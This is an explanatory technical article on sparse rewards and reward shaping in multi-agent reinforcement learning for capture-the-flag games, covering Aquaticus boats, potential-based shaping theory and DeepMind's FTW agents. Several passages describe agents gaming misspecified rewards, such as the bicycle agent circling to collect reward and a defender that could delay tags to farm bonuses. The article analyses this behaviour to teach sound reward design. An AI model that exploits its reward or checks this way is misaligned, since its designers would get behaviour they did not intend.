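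Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divided each episode into m equal segments and gave the learner feedback after each one. When the feedback was the sum of the rewards, using more segments hardly helped. When the feedback was only yes or no, the regret bound contained the factor exp(H · r_max / 2m), where H is the number of steps in an episode and r_max is the largest possible reward per step. If H · r_max is 20, this factor is about 22,000 for one segment, 148 for two and 12 for four. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth of this kind. An extension, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), lets the algorithm look at each finished episode before deciding where to divide it.

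Late feedback can greatly increase the number of episodes needed for learning, even when the episodes are very short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) gave an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes alone in a broad class of problems. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities in the reward function. With a reward after each step, the number of episodes grows only with the square of the number of unknowns.

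These models fit some games better than others. In all of them except the one by Chatterji and colleagues, each step has its own reward, but the learner sees it only as part of a total or through a yes-or-no answer. That resembles a match decided on points in which the player learns only the final result. A player that can see the score throughout already knows when the points came, but still has to find out which earlier moves made them possible.

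### Teammates who share the credit

In a team game, the shared result also depends on the actions of several players. If five Dota 2 players each make 20,000 decisions, one win or loss follows 100,000 decisions. The policy-gradient formula uses the same result, z, for all five, so a player who stood still throughout a won match receives as much credit as the one who destroyed the enemy base.

Suppose a team wins 50% of its matches when one player stands idle and 55% when that player helps. If the player does each half the time, the average win rate is 52.5%. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and the average is subtracted, the learning update for idling is multiplied by +0.475 after a win and −0.525 after a loss. The multiplier averages −0.025, which discourages idling, but the noise in a single match is about twenty times as large. Detecting the five-point difference takes about 800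 matches with the player idle and 800 with it helping, while its teammates keep changing how they play. An untrained player may even get in its teammates' way, in which case idling is the better choice until it learns to help.

She, Gupta and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that shared rewards tend to make agents lazy and purely individual ones selfish. They tested two agents collecting coins on a line of 13 cells. A coin earned the team 0.25 points if one agent reached it and 1 point if both arrived together, but the team received its total only after 200 steps. When the researchers spread the total over time but not between the agents, each agent kept to its own half of the line partway through training. When they also divided it between the agents, the two tended to move together and learned much faster, though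 both versions ended with similar policies. The test is very small, but it separates the problem of when the team earned its points from the problem of which agent earned them, which are mixed together in a real match.

Rewarding each player only for its own events is not a simple solution, because a defender who keeps the enemy away may never score. OpenAI Five used an adjustable mix of individual and team rewards, called team spirit, and other methods estimate each player's contribution.

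### How the opponent affects what a result reveals

How much a player can learn from a result also depends on its opponent. A player that beats its opponent in 1% of matches has a 72% chance (0.99³²) of going without a win in a batch of 32, and a batch without wins gives it almost nothing to learn from.

Rare wins also make improvements harder to detect. Suppose the chance of winning follows a logistic curve in the difference in skill between the two players, as the Elo rating system for chess assumes. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so an improvement that raises the win rate from 50% to 51% against an equal opponent raises it only from 1% to about 1.04% against a much stronger one. The table shows how many matches the player must play with each version of the policy to detect this improvement at two standard errors.

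| Win rate | Chance of no win in 32 matches | Information per result, in bits | Matches needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 0 | 1.00 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 3% | 0.47 | 56,000 |
| 1% | 72% | 0.08 | 505,000 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 0.01 | 5 million |

The third column measures how uncertain the result is beforehand, in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The same flat curve causes the exponential factor that Du and colleagues found. They explain that when the feedback is nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, good actions are hard to tell from bad ones. A player therefore learns as little per match from very weak opponents, which it beats 99% of the time, as from very strong ones, which it beats 1% of the time.

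Event rewards help because a player that almost always loses may still grab a flag occasionally and be rewarded for it. A player rewarded only for the match outcome needs opponents close to its own level, which is one reason Jaderberg and colleagues matched their capture-the-flag agents by skill. In self-play, opponents change during training, so an action that was slightly better 20,000 matches ago may no longer be better against the current opponent.

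## Marine capture the flag: hand-made rewards between the events

In Kliem and Dasgupta's boat game, a player receives no reward between scored events, such as grabs and tags. Kliem and Dasgupta added small rewards of their own design, such as a bonus for coming close to the opponent. This technique, called reward shaping, lets the player earn something for progress before a scored event occurs.

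The game is a two-player version of Aquaticus. According to West Point's *Project Aquaticus* page, the project began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015 and moved to the US Military Academy at West Point in 2019. Its original subject was teamwork between robot boats and people in motorized kayaks.

### What the players score

| Event | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Defender tags the attacker before a grab, or the attacker leaves the field | −1 | +2 |
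| Defender tags the attacker after a grab | −2 | +1 |
| Attacker grabs the flag | +1 | −1 |
| Attacker brings the flag home | +2 | −2 |
| Attacker tags the defender, or the defender leaves the field | +2 | −2 |

In training, Kliem and Dasgupta multiplied these points by 50, so the defender receives 100 for a tag before the grab, 50 for a tag after it and −100 for leaving the field. In the original points, a defender that tags the attacker before the grab earns two. If it tags the attacker only after the flag is taken, it loses one point for the grab and gains one for the tag, ending the round with zero.

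The edge of the field is particularly hard to learn. The reward is zero just inside the line and −100 just outside it, and the round ends as soon as the learning boat crosses. The boat can therefore discover at most one point per round on a boundary 480 metres long. The reward for tagging also jumps abruptly, from zero when the defender is eleven metres from the attacker to 100 at ten metres.

### Three extra rewards

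Kliem and Dasgupta turned both cliffs into slopes. Their boundary term is a penalty that grows as the boat nears the edge. If d is the distance to the nearest edge in metres, the penalty is

ρ = −0.75 + 0.0375d for d from 10 to 20,
ρ = −1.5 + 0.1125d for d below 10,

and zero further in. The boat thus loses nothing at 20 metres, 0.375 per step at 10 metres and 1.5 per step at the edge itself. (The constants come from the DQN experiments. Some have a sign in print that contradicts the formula, corrected here, and the distances follow from where the lines meet each other and reach zero.)

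The tag term is a bonus for being near the opponent. With d now the distance between the boats, it is

ρ = 0.75 − 0.025d for d from 20 to 30,
ρ = 1.75 − 0.075d for d from 10 to 20,

and zero beyond that. It rises from nothing at 30 metres to 1 per step at the edge of tagging range, so the defender can learn that it is getting warmer before it has ever made a tag.

The energy term encourages a boat to save energy, although the game's rules don't reward this. A boat receives 0.5 for staying stopped, 0.4 for otherwise repeating its last action and −0.5 for changing speed or heading. A real boat that wastes less energy can stay on the water longer.

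### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In lecture slides on the theory of shaping, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle received a reward for driving towards its goal and no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on half of every lap.

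Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is high for promising states and low for poor ones. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem states that any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a round of three steps, with the usual discounting:

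(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and the last survive. This is a telescoping sum, and for a round of T steps it comes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state that ends a round, the first part disappears. The shaped return is then

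G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

The player cannot change the state it starts in, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. With this kind of reward, an agent learning to ride a bicycle would lose whatever it had gained by riding toward the goal when it rode away again.

Without the condition on final states, some rounds could end in a state with a potential of 1 and others in a state with a potential of 0. The leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) would then be a bonus for ending in a state with the higher potential, and the player might learn to seek such states.

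Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any extra reward without this form, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy look best. Such a reward may be harmless in a given task, but its designer has no guarantee of that.

The theorem leaves the choice of Φ open. As Klassen points out, the ideal potential is the optimal value function. Every state then has a shaped value of zero. The best action in each state has an estimate of zero and all others are negative, so the player only needs to look one step ahead. A designer who knew this function would not need learning, but a rough guess at it can still help. In one test in the 1999 paper, the player had to collect four numbered flags on a grid in order and then reach a goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly, so each flag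 raised the potential by t/5.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). Potential-based shaping is therefore similar to starting every estimate at one instead of zero, since both change where the player explores first without changing the goal.

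### The same theorem with several players

With two learning players, there is no single best policy to preserve. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that shaping instead preserves the Nash equilibria. The proof uses the same telescoping sum. If all other players' policies are fixed, shaping shifts the return of each of the remaining player's policies by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so that player's best replies don't change. Therefore, if every player was giving a best reply before shaping, every player still is afterward.

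But most games have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small two-player game. The first player chooses between a safe branch worth 9 points and a risky one, where the players receive 10 points if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they do not. Without shaping, 72% of pairs learned to coordinate on the 10 points. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%, while one that favoured mismatched actions lowered it to zero, and those pairs settled on the safe branch.

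Even the bad potential never led the players to mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. They did learn to mismatch when they received a bonus without the potential form, 30 points for entering the mismatch state. With that bonus, the pair earned a net 20 for mismatching, against 10 for coordinating.

In a competitive game, the result means that potential-based shaping will not make a poor strategy look sound in equilibrium. The result does not guarantee that two players learning at the same time will reach an equilibrium.

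### Whether the boat rewards meet the condition

Kliem and Dasgupta cite the potential form and say they use it, but the formulas they print for the three terms do not have that form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison of shaping methods for walking robots, distinguishes direct shaping, in which the player receives the value of Φ at each step, from potential-based shaping, in which it receives the improvement in Φ. The printed tag and boundary terms are direct shaping because they depend only on the current distance.

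Suppose both boats stop eleven metres apart. The tag formula gives the defender 1.75 − 0.075 × 11, or 0.925, on every step. A potential-based reward for staying in the same state is (γ − 1)Φ, so at γ = 0.99 the potential would have to be −92.5 to match the formula. At twelve metres, it would have to be −85. With those potentials, the defender would lose about 6.6 points by closing in from twelve metres to eleven. The printed formula gives it a bonus for that move, so no choice of Φ fits both staying still and closing in.

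Because of this difference, a defender can earn more points by delaying a tag. Suppose the attacker has just grabbed the flag, and the defender can tag the attacker at once for 50 points. If the defender instead follows at eleven metres for 20 steps and then makes the tag, it collects about 16.8 points in discounted bonuses and 40.9 for the delayed tag, or 57.7 in all, provided the attacker is still in the defender's half by then. Kliem and Dasgupta do not report a defender that behaved like this, and before a grab the full 100 points for a tag still outweigh the bonus for following.

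The printed formulas may be the potentials, and the program may have taken their differences. If so, the tag and boundary terms would satisfy the theorem, provided the potential was zero at the end of each round. The energy term would still fail, because it depends on the boat's last two actions and not on a change of state. A boat that stays parked forever collects 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50 points in discounted bonuses, which is as much as one tag after a grab. This failure is deliberate, since the term is meant to change what the boat aims for.

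### One defender and two scripted attackers

Kliem and Dasgupta trained only the defender. Each attacker followed fixed rules, which made the task an ordinary Markov decision process. The easy attacker sailed back and forth along one path between its base and the flag and ignored the defender. The hard attacker steered around the defender on its way in and out.

Each training run lasted at least 600,000 steps, or roughly 16 hours. Kliem and Dasgupta do not state how many runs they made with each reward, a serious gap because two runs of the same algorithm with different random numbers can differ widely.

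They trained DQN defenders on four versions of the reward and tested them every 50,000 steps. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are for the easy attacker, and the last is for defenders that trained and played against the hard attacker. The averages are calculated from the printed scores and cover all eight tests from 50,000 to 400,000 steps.

| Reward | Best test, in steps | Score at best test | Score at 400,000 steps | Average, easy attacker | Average, hard attacker |
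|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events only | 400,000 | 12 | 12 | −21 | −36 |
| Events and tag term | 200,000 | 10 | −19 | −11 | −9 |
| Events and boundary term | 100,000 | 18 | −36 | 0 | −8 |
| Events and both terms | 50,000 | 22 | −4 | 4 | −14 |

Kliem and Dasgupta consider training to have converged when the defender gets its best test score. By that measure, the tag term halves the training time, the boundary term cuts it by three quarters, and both together cut it by seven eighths. But the defenders did not maintain their best scores. With both terms, the defender made eleven tags in the test at 50,000 steps, and the attacker never reached the flag. At 300,000 steps, the attacker grabbed the flag nine times and brought it home four times. The defender without shaping reached its best score only in the last test, at 400,000 steps, after scoring −34 at 350,000. There is no evidence that its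 peak was any more stable.

The averages are a fairer comparison, since they do not depend on one lucky test. All three shaped rewards had better averages than the event rewards alone against both attackers, so the gain from shaping is probably real. However, shaping only made the agents play less badly on average, as every average against the hard attacker is negative, and it is uncertain how much training time shaping saves.

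PPO gave steadier results. Against the easy attacker, shaping shortened training and left the final score about the same. Against the hard attacker, it also shortened training but lowered the final scores by about 20%. Kliem and Dasgupta then doubled the slopes of the tag and boundary terms. The defender's score against the hard attacker settled between 20 and 30 within 400,000 steps instead of 550,000, and the loss in score disappeared.

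Those 150,000 steps are the difference between two versions of shaping, not between shaping and none. They take about four hours to compute, while testing each further slope takes a 16-hour run. The best slope may also depend on the opponent. For the easy attacker, Kliem and Dasgupta report in one place that the steeper slopes slowed learning and lowered the score, and in another that they saved 5,000 to 10,000 steps. Halving the slopes made the defender worse against both attackers. With DQN, tripling them sometimes raised the best score, but reaching it took much longer.

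### What the defenders learned to do

The most useful reward term depended on the opponent. Against the easy attacker, the boundary term helped PPO more than the tag term. It kept the defender away from the edges, which gave it more chances to make a tag because the attacker's fixed path ran close to the middle of the field. The hard attacker went around a defender that stayed in the middle, so the tag term worked better there because it led the defender to chase the attacker.

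The two terms also conflicted. When both were used against the hard attacker, the defender chased its opponent over the boundary and lost points. Kliem and Dasgupta dealt with this by weighting the boundary term more heavily than the tag term, about twice as much for PPO and eight times as much for DQN. Although each term is simple, the designer has to balance them by trial and error.

With the energy term, the defender learned to park near its own flag. The hard attacker avoided the defender on the way in, grabbed the flag and came within tagging range on the way out. The defender saved energy, but its score fell by 50 to 60%. This drop seems to contradict Kliem and Dasgupta, who count the result as evidence that a designer can add a second objective without a significant loss of performance.

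### Mixing and ordering the opponents

A defender trained against one attacker did much worse against the other, and shaping hardly changed this. Kliem and Dasgupta therefore tried two ways of training a defender to face both attackers, using PPO and the steeper versions of the tag and boundary terms.

First they drew the attacker at random for each round. The defender's scores did not settle within 800,000 steps with event rewards alone, but they did with shaping. The policy trained with shaping played about as well against each attacker as a policy trained against only that attacker.

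The other method was a curriculum, in which the defender trained against the easy attacker for 150,000 steps and then against the hard one up to 800,000. Without shaping, its score against the easy attacker fell as it practised on the hard one. With shaping, it improved against the hard attacker and kept its skill against the easy one. The result was the same when the defender spent 550,000 steps on the hard attacker first and then switched to the easy one.

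A plausible reason is that both shaping terms reward behaviour useful against any attacker. The edge does not move, and a defender always has to come within ten metres to make a tag. A reward for each step near the opponent reinforces these skills in every round, whereas event rewards are rare and mostly reflect the current opponent's habits. The experiment does not rule out other explanations, and two scripted attackers are a narrow sample of the opponents a boat might meet.

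### Trained boats at sea

In October 2023, six teams from universities and defence laboratories played marine capture the flag in Australia, with two robot boats on each side. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes 22 games and more than three and a half hours of play. Some boats followed hand-written rules, while others ran policies trained in Pyquaticus, a simulator written in Python that can run many games at once. The baseline was a default team of one attacker and one defender, both of which reacted little to their opponents.

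| Per game, on average | Default team | Rule-based teams | Trained teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 9 | 15 | 20 |
| Grabs | 3 | 4 | under 1 |
| Captures | 1 | 2 | under 1 |
| Tags | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 5 | 8 | under 1 |

The trained boats made as many tags as the rule-based ones, but they hardly ever attacked. They circled near their own flag or stayed near the sides of the field, and two trained teams rarely engaged each other when they met. The best rule-based strategy was a very simple one in which both boats attacked until an opponent entered their half, then both went back to tag it and attacked again. The tagged boat's teammate then had to defend alone against two attackers.

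Beason and colleagues attribute the trained boats' caution to sparse rewards. The boats seldom reached the enemy flag in training and brought it home even less often, so a boat that decided to attack had to take many more actions before earning any reward for it. The default rewards also discouraged attacks. A boat earned 50 for a grab and 100 for a capture, but its team lost 100 when an opponent tagged it. If an attack can end only in a full capture or in a tag before the grab, and rewards are not discounted, attacking pays off only when it succeeds more than 40% of the time. An untrained attacker succeeds far less often. The entrants used modified versions of these rewards, but the changes did not solve the problem.

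Some entrants first trained six separate behaviours, called options, such as picking up the flag, guarding it or shielding a teammate. They then trained a second policy to choose among them. This policy makes fewer decisions than one that controls every small steering movement, so it is easier to work out which decision led to a capture. These boats learned faster and played slightly more aggressively, but they too tended to defend or do nothing. Training against a series of harder opponents also helped boats play better and learn faster, but it did not make their play less cautious.

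Other factors confounded the comparison between learning and rules. A change of venue disrupted the trained boats' configuration, and several of these boats stayed so close to the edges of the field that wind and waves pushed them out. The averages also combine games against different opponents, and games between two passive teams lowered the trained boats' scores. Beason and colleagues expected better results from rewards that favoured attack more strongly.

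Public competitions followed, with three boats on each side. *The First International Maritime Capture the Flag Competition* (Dasgupta, Novitzky and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 event, after which the best entries also ran on real boats. *FIRST CALL FOR PARTICIPATION* (Dasgupta, 2025) invited entries for a second round that year, and *From Hulls to Hovering*, a set of West Point slides by Crossman, Shah and colleagues, lists a third for 2026. Entrants may use reinforcement learning or any other technique. Researchers also use the game to study teams. In *Transformer Guided Coevolution*, Rajbhandari, Dasgupta and Sofge (2025) trained a population of players by self-play and trained a neural network to pick teams from it.

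### Learning the reward from imperfect players

A designer who shapes rewards by hand has to know which situations are promising and how much each is worth. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, tried to learn this from recorded games instead. Their method belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a player's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Most such methods need expert players. SPLASH needs only a way of ranking games from worse to better, and it produces the ranking automatically:

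1. A person plays a team of two boats by choosing among seven options for each, such as "attack", "flank", "guard" and "retreat". The researchers recorded 50 games against a scripted team, of which the person won 47.
2. A neural network learns to predict the person's choice in each state. This is behavioural cloning, and it yields a policy that imitates the person.
3. The cloned policy plays 100 games at each of four noise levels, replacing between half and all of its choices with random ones. The method assumes that more noise means worse play. Games in which the boats do nothing rank last.
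4. The method pairs games from different noise levels and throws out every pair in which the supposedly better game had a worse result or score.
5. A second network learns a reward R(s) for each state that agrees with the ranking.

In the last step, the predicted chance that game j is better than game i is

exp(Σⱼ R(s)) / (exp(Σᵢ R(s)) + exp(Σⱼ R(s))),

where each sum covers the states of one game, sampled every 40 steps. If the rewards add up to 3 in one game and 1 in the other, for example, the first has a predicted chance of 88% of being the better one. Training adjusts R until the predictions match the ranking.

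An earlier method, D-REX, uses the same idea but compares short stretches of play. It only forms pairs in which the better stretch starts no earlier than the worse one, which favours rewards that rise over time. That suits a robot learning to walk, but in a contest a team can lose ground, and the final minutes of a lost game may be much worse than its start. SPLASH therefore compares whole games and adds the condition that the last state of a won game should have a higher reward than the first state of either game in the pair, and the last state of a lost game should have a lower reward than either first state. Another term penalizes sudden jumps in R between neighbouring samples.

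The learned reward's totals matched the true difference in captures well, and much more closely than D-REX's did, even for games that went better than any in the training data. Within a single game, the learned reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while the D-REX reward was too noisy to show either clearly.

SPLASH has not shown that such a reward speeds up learning, because the researchers did not train any player on it. Their successful player was the policy cloned in the second step, which won 99 of 100 simulated games against the scripted team. A policy cloned from the steering commands in the same recordings, instead of the options, won 2 of 100. Most of that difference comes from the ready-made behaviours, which already contain the skills of steering, guarding and tagging.

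Giving the agent R(s) in every state would also have the problem of direct shaping. If the learned function were used as a potential instead, and the agent received only the discounted change in that potential, the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell would hold however inaccurate the function was.

### Three games on the Charles River

The cloned policy then played the scripted team with real boats on the Charles River in Boston. It lost the first game by two captures to one, won the second by the same score and drew the third at two each. At the 99% win rate it had in simulation, it would have had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of winning no more than one of the three games. Three games are therefore enough to show that it played worse on the water than in simulation, but far too few to tell which team was better.

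*Pyquaticus* (Crowley, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the same games in more detail. The policy's plan still worked on the river, where one boat lured both opponents forward and tagged them while the other went around the side for the flag. Its boats made 17 tags in the three games, and the scripted team made 3. But the current repeatedly pushed the flanking boat out of bounds, and it then had to return to base. In the simulator used for the recordings, boats bounced off the edge of the field and stayed in play, so the person had no reason to avoid the edge and the policy did not learn to. The policy also swung between extreme headings when it tried to hold a course, which made the real boats weave.

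The researchers have since removed the invisible walls, improved the boat model and given players access to past observations, from which a policy could infer a current. They also plan to add currents to the simulator. However, their river games tested imitation rather than a policy learned from rewards. Tests of reinforcement learning on real boats, in teams of three, were still under way when they wrote, and Crowley-Dolen (2026) also describes the use of reinforcement learning in real multiplayer maritime games as lacking.

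## Quake III capture the flag: rewards learned from match results

The SPLASH researchers learned a reward from recorded games but did not train a player on it. In 2018, Jaderberg and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had already trained players on rewards learned from match results instead of recordings. They listed the game events that could earn a reward, and the training process determined how much each event should be worth. They named the resulting agent For The Win (FTW).

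### The game and its thirteen events

Two teams of two play for five minutes, and the team with more flag captures wins. The maps vary at random between matches, so agents cannot memorise a layout. Some are indoor mazes and others are open, hilly country. To score, a player picks up the enemy flag by touching it, carries it home and touches its own flag. A team cannot score while its own flag is away from its base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its base after a delay. The carrier's teammate can then pick up the dropped flag, or a player from the team that owns it can return it to base by touching it.

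Each agent receives an 84 by 84 pixel image from its character's viewpoint 15 times a second and picks one of 540 actions each time. These actions are all the combinations of five options for turning, three for looking up or down, three for stepping sideways, three for moving forward or back, and two each for tagging and jumping. A match lasts 4,500 steps. Teammates act separately and cannot communicate outside the game.

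The table shows the points Quake III gives for some events and whether Jaderberg and colleagues started the learned reward for each event as a bonus (+) or a penalty (−).

| Event | Quake's default points | Starting sign |
|---|---|---|
| Player captures the flag | 6 | + |
| Player picks up the enemy flag | 1 | + |
| Player returns its own flag | 1 | + |
| Player tags an opponent carrying the flag | 2 | + |
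| Player tags an opponent without the flag | 1 | + |
| Teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| Teammate picks up the enemy flag | 0 | + |
| Teammate returns the flag | 0 | + |
| Opponent tags the player while it carries the flag | 0 | − |
| Opponent tags the player without the flag | 0 | − |
| Opponents capture the flag | 0 | − |
| Opponents pick up the flag | 0 | − |
| Opponents return their flag | 0 | − |

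Quake's points are a poor guide to winning because a player loses no points when the other team scores. A player that picks up and captures four flags in a 5–4 defeat earns at least 28 points, while one that picks up and captures the only flag in a 1–0 win may earn seven.

### Two levels of learning

Each FTW agent has its own table w of 13 numbers, one for each event. Its reward at step t is

rₜ = w(eₜ),

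where eₜ is the event at that step, and the reward is zero when nothing happens. At the inner level, a policy-gradient method trains the agent's network to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards. The inner level makes no direct use of the match result.

The outer level looks for the table that makes the agent's team most likely to win. It also tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings of the learning process such as the size of each update. A new table affects winning only after an agent has trained with it for a while, so Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once and let the more successful ones replace the others. This method, population-based training, repeats the following steps:

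1. The system picks one agent at random and three others of similar skill, and splits the four into two teams at random.
2. After the match, it updates the agents' Elo ratings. It treats a team's strength as the sum of its players' ratings.
3. From time to time, it compares an agent with another one and uses their ratings to estimate how often two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second.
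4. If the gap is large enough, the weaker agent copies the stronger one's network, reward table and hyperparameters.
5. Each copied reward weight then has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. Most hyperparameters change in the same way.
6. The agent trains for 1,000 matches before it can copy again.

The published threshold for copying is a win probability of 70%. The rule is ambiguously worded, but it probably means that the weaker agent copies the stronger one when the stronger one's team would win at least 70% of their matches. If the players within each team are identical, that corresponds to a gap of about 74 rating points between the agents.

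The matchmaking in the first step keeps results uncertain. If the first agent would beat another with probability p, the chance of picking that other agent is proportional to

exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6.

An equally skilled agent is thus about 18 times as likely to join the match as one that the first agent would beat 90% of the time. The rule applies to teammates as well as opponents, because the system picks the players before it forms the teams.

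### One cycle with invented numbers

Suppose agents A and B meet on opposite sides, and only three of their 13 weights matter in this match.

| | Weight in A's table | A's events | Weight in B's table | B's events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the flag | +1.5 | 6 | +0.8 | 4 |
| Captures the flag | +1.0 | 1 | +1.5 | 3 |
| Opponents capture the flag | −0.5 | 3 | −1.2 | 1 |

Ignoring discounting, A collects 9 + 1 − 1.5 = 8.5 and B collects 3.2 + 4.5 − 1.2 = 6.5. A has earned more by its own table, although its team lost 3–1. The inner level keeps training A to pick up flags because A's table rewards that most.

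The outer level ignores both totals and records a win for B. After many such matches, A is rated 1,000 and B 1,080. Two copies of B would then beat two copies of A about 72% of the time, so A copies B's network and table. On average, 0.65 of the 13 copied weights change. This time the penalty for an enemy capture goes from −1.2 to −1.44, and A trains with the new penalty for 1,000 matches. If the harsher penalty makes A defend better and win more, other agents will eventually copy it from A. If A falls behind, it will copy another agent's table and lose the change.

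Without the outer level, a table like A's could cause the same problem as the bonus in the bicycle experiment. If the reward for a pick-up is larger than the penalty for being tagged, two teammates could gain reward by repeatedly losing the flag and picking it up again. Potential-based shaping rules out such a loop in advance, whereas population-based training can only remove agents that lose matches because of it.

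Match results are much more useful at the outer level than at the inner one. The outer level adjusts only 13 weights and a few hyperparameters, compared with 4,500 actions per match at the inner level. It also acts only on large differences in win rate, which can be detected after few matches. For example, a win rate of 70% is two standard errors above 50% after about 21 matches. However, the agent copies the network and the table together, so a poor weight can spread because it belongs to an agent with a good network.

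The search is also slow. Each agent played about 450,000 matches, or two billion steps, which would take more than four years of continuous play. An agent must wait 1,000 matches between copies, so it can copy at most about 450 times. That allows each weight about 22 changes of 20%, and doubling a weight takes four increases. Jaderberg and colleagues list the method's greediness as a limitation, since it favours whatever wins soon, and they also found it hard to keep the population diverse.

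### What each part of the method added

To find out which parts of the agent mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues trained simpler versions of it, separately on indoor and outdoor maps. The simplest version trained by self-play, with the match result as its only reward from the game. It learned nothing, even though every version also trained on two side tasks, predicting rewards and learning to change what appeared on the screen. Such tasks can train a network's vision when the game's own rewards are rare.

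Replacing the match result with Quake's points as the reward was enough for the agent to start learning. The self-play agent trained on these points improved but levelled off below strong human players, defined as the top fifth of the 40 people in the evaluation. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), published alongside the *Science* version of their paper, includes training curves that show the full FTW agent passing average human players after around 100,000 matches and strong ones after around 180,000.

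That comparison changes several things at once. A test called fetch, which is capture the flag without opponents, separates them better. Two copies of an agent collected as many flags as they could on indoor maps they had not seen. None of the agents in the table had trained on this task.

| Agent | What it adds to the agent above | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's points | | 9 |
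| Population with Quake's points | 30 agents, matchmaking, tuned hyperparameters | 14 |
| Learned rewards | Reward tables that change during training | 23 |
| Full FTW agent | Two-timescale memory | 37 |

The increase from 14 to 23 flags comes from the learned rewards, because the two agents have the same network and the same population-based training. The increase from 23 to 37 comes from a different network. The simpler agents have one recurrent network that updates its memory at every step. The full agent adds a second one that updates only every few steps, initially between 5 and 20, and an external memory that stores and recalls earlier experience. In this test, the new memory added more flags than the learned rewards did.

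Fetch measures how well two agents explore a maze and divide the work, but not how well they defend or whether they win. The learned table might matter more in a real match, since five of its 13 weights are penalties for what opponents do. Agents with more of these parts also generally performed better in the full tournaments.

Even the gain from 14 to 23 could come partly from rewarding more events, not from adjusting their weights. Quake's points are zero for seven of the 13 events, including all five that hurt the player, while the learned tables start with a non-zero weight for every event. A population that kept the same starting tables throughout training would have separated the two explanations, but Jaderberg and colleagues did not include one.

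### How the weights changed during training

The evolved weights suggest that adjusting them did matter. Early in training, picking up the enemy flag had a large weight in the agents' tables. This weight later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled.

This order makes sense for a beginner, because picking up a flag is halfway to a capture. Once agents capture flags regularly, rewarding pick-ups adds little, and matches depend more on stopping the other team. A fixed table has to use the same rewards at both stages.

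The agents' behaviour also changed during training. They learned early to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. Midway through, they often followed a teammate, but they mostly stopped doing so later. Towards the end they defended their own base more often, while the penalty for enemy captures grew. The growing penalty may have caused this, but opponents were also becoming better attackers, which would make defence more valuable whatever the rewards were.

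### Whether the agents won through faster reactions

An agent can also win matches by aiming better, whatever its reward. FTW agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. About 80% of the agents' attempts succeeded, compared with 48% of humans' attempts. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them, the agents won less often against scripted opponents but still more often than humans did.

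For the 2019 version, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their matches against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. Two professional game testers who had been looking for weaknesses won 30%. In the 2018 study, testers learned to beat the original agents consistently on one fixed map after spending six hours studying the routes the agents usually took. On changing maps, they won a quarter of their matches.

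### How much of the shaping people still did

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote in 2018 that learned rewards removed "the need for manual reward shaping", and in 2019 that the agents learned from "a single reinforcement signal per match". The second description fits only the outer level. At the inner level, an agent received a reward every time one of the 13 events occurred. The agent trained on only one signal per match stayed at the level of random play.

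People also did part of the shaping. They chose the 13 events, most of which concern flags and tags and are obviously relevant to winning, and decided which were good and which were bad. The outer level could not reverse those decisions, because raising or lowering a weight by 20% never changes its sign. If letting an opponent pick up the flag and then ambushing that opponent had turned out to be useful, the outer level could have made the penalty for the pick-up very small but not turned it into a bonus.

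The starting weights for the 13 events may have been equal in size. The printed formula multiplies each event's sign by a random factor between 0.1 and 10, and nothing in it indicates that the factor differs between events. If each agent drew only one factor, evolution produced all the differences in size between its weights.

The method automated the choice of reward sizes, which Kliem and Dasgupta made by trial and error in the boat game. FTW's reward weights adapted during a single training run as the opponents improved, but this required training 30 agents instead of one.

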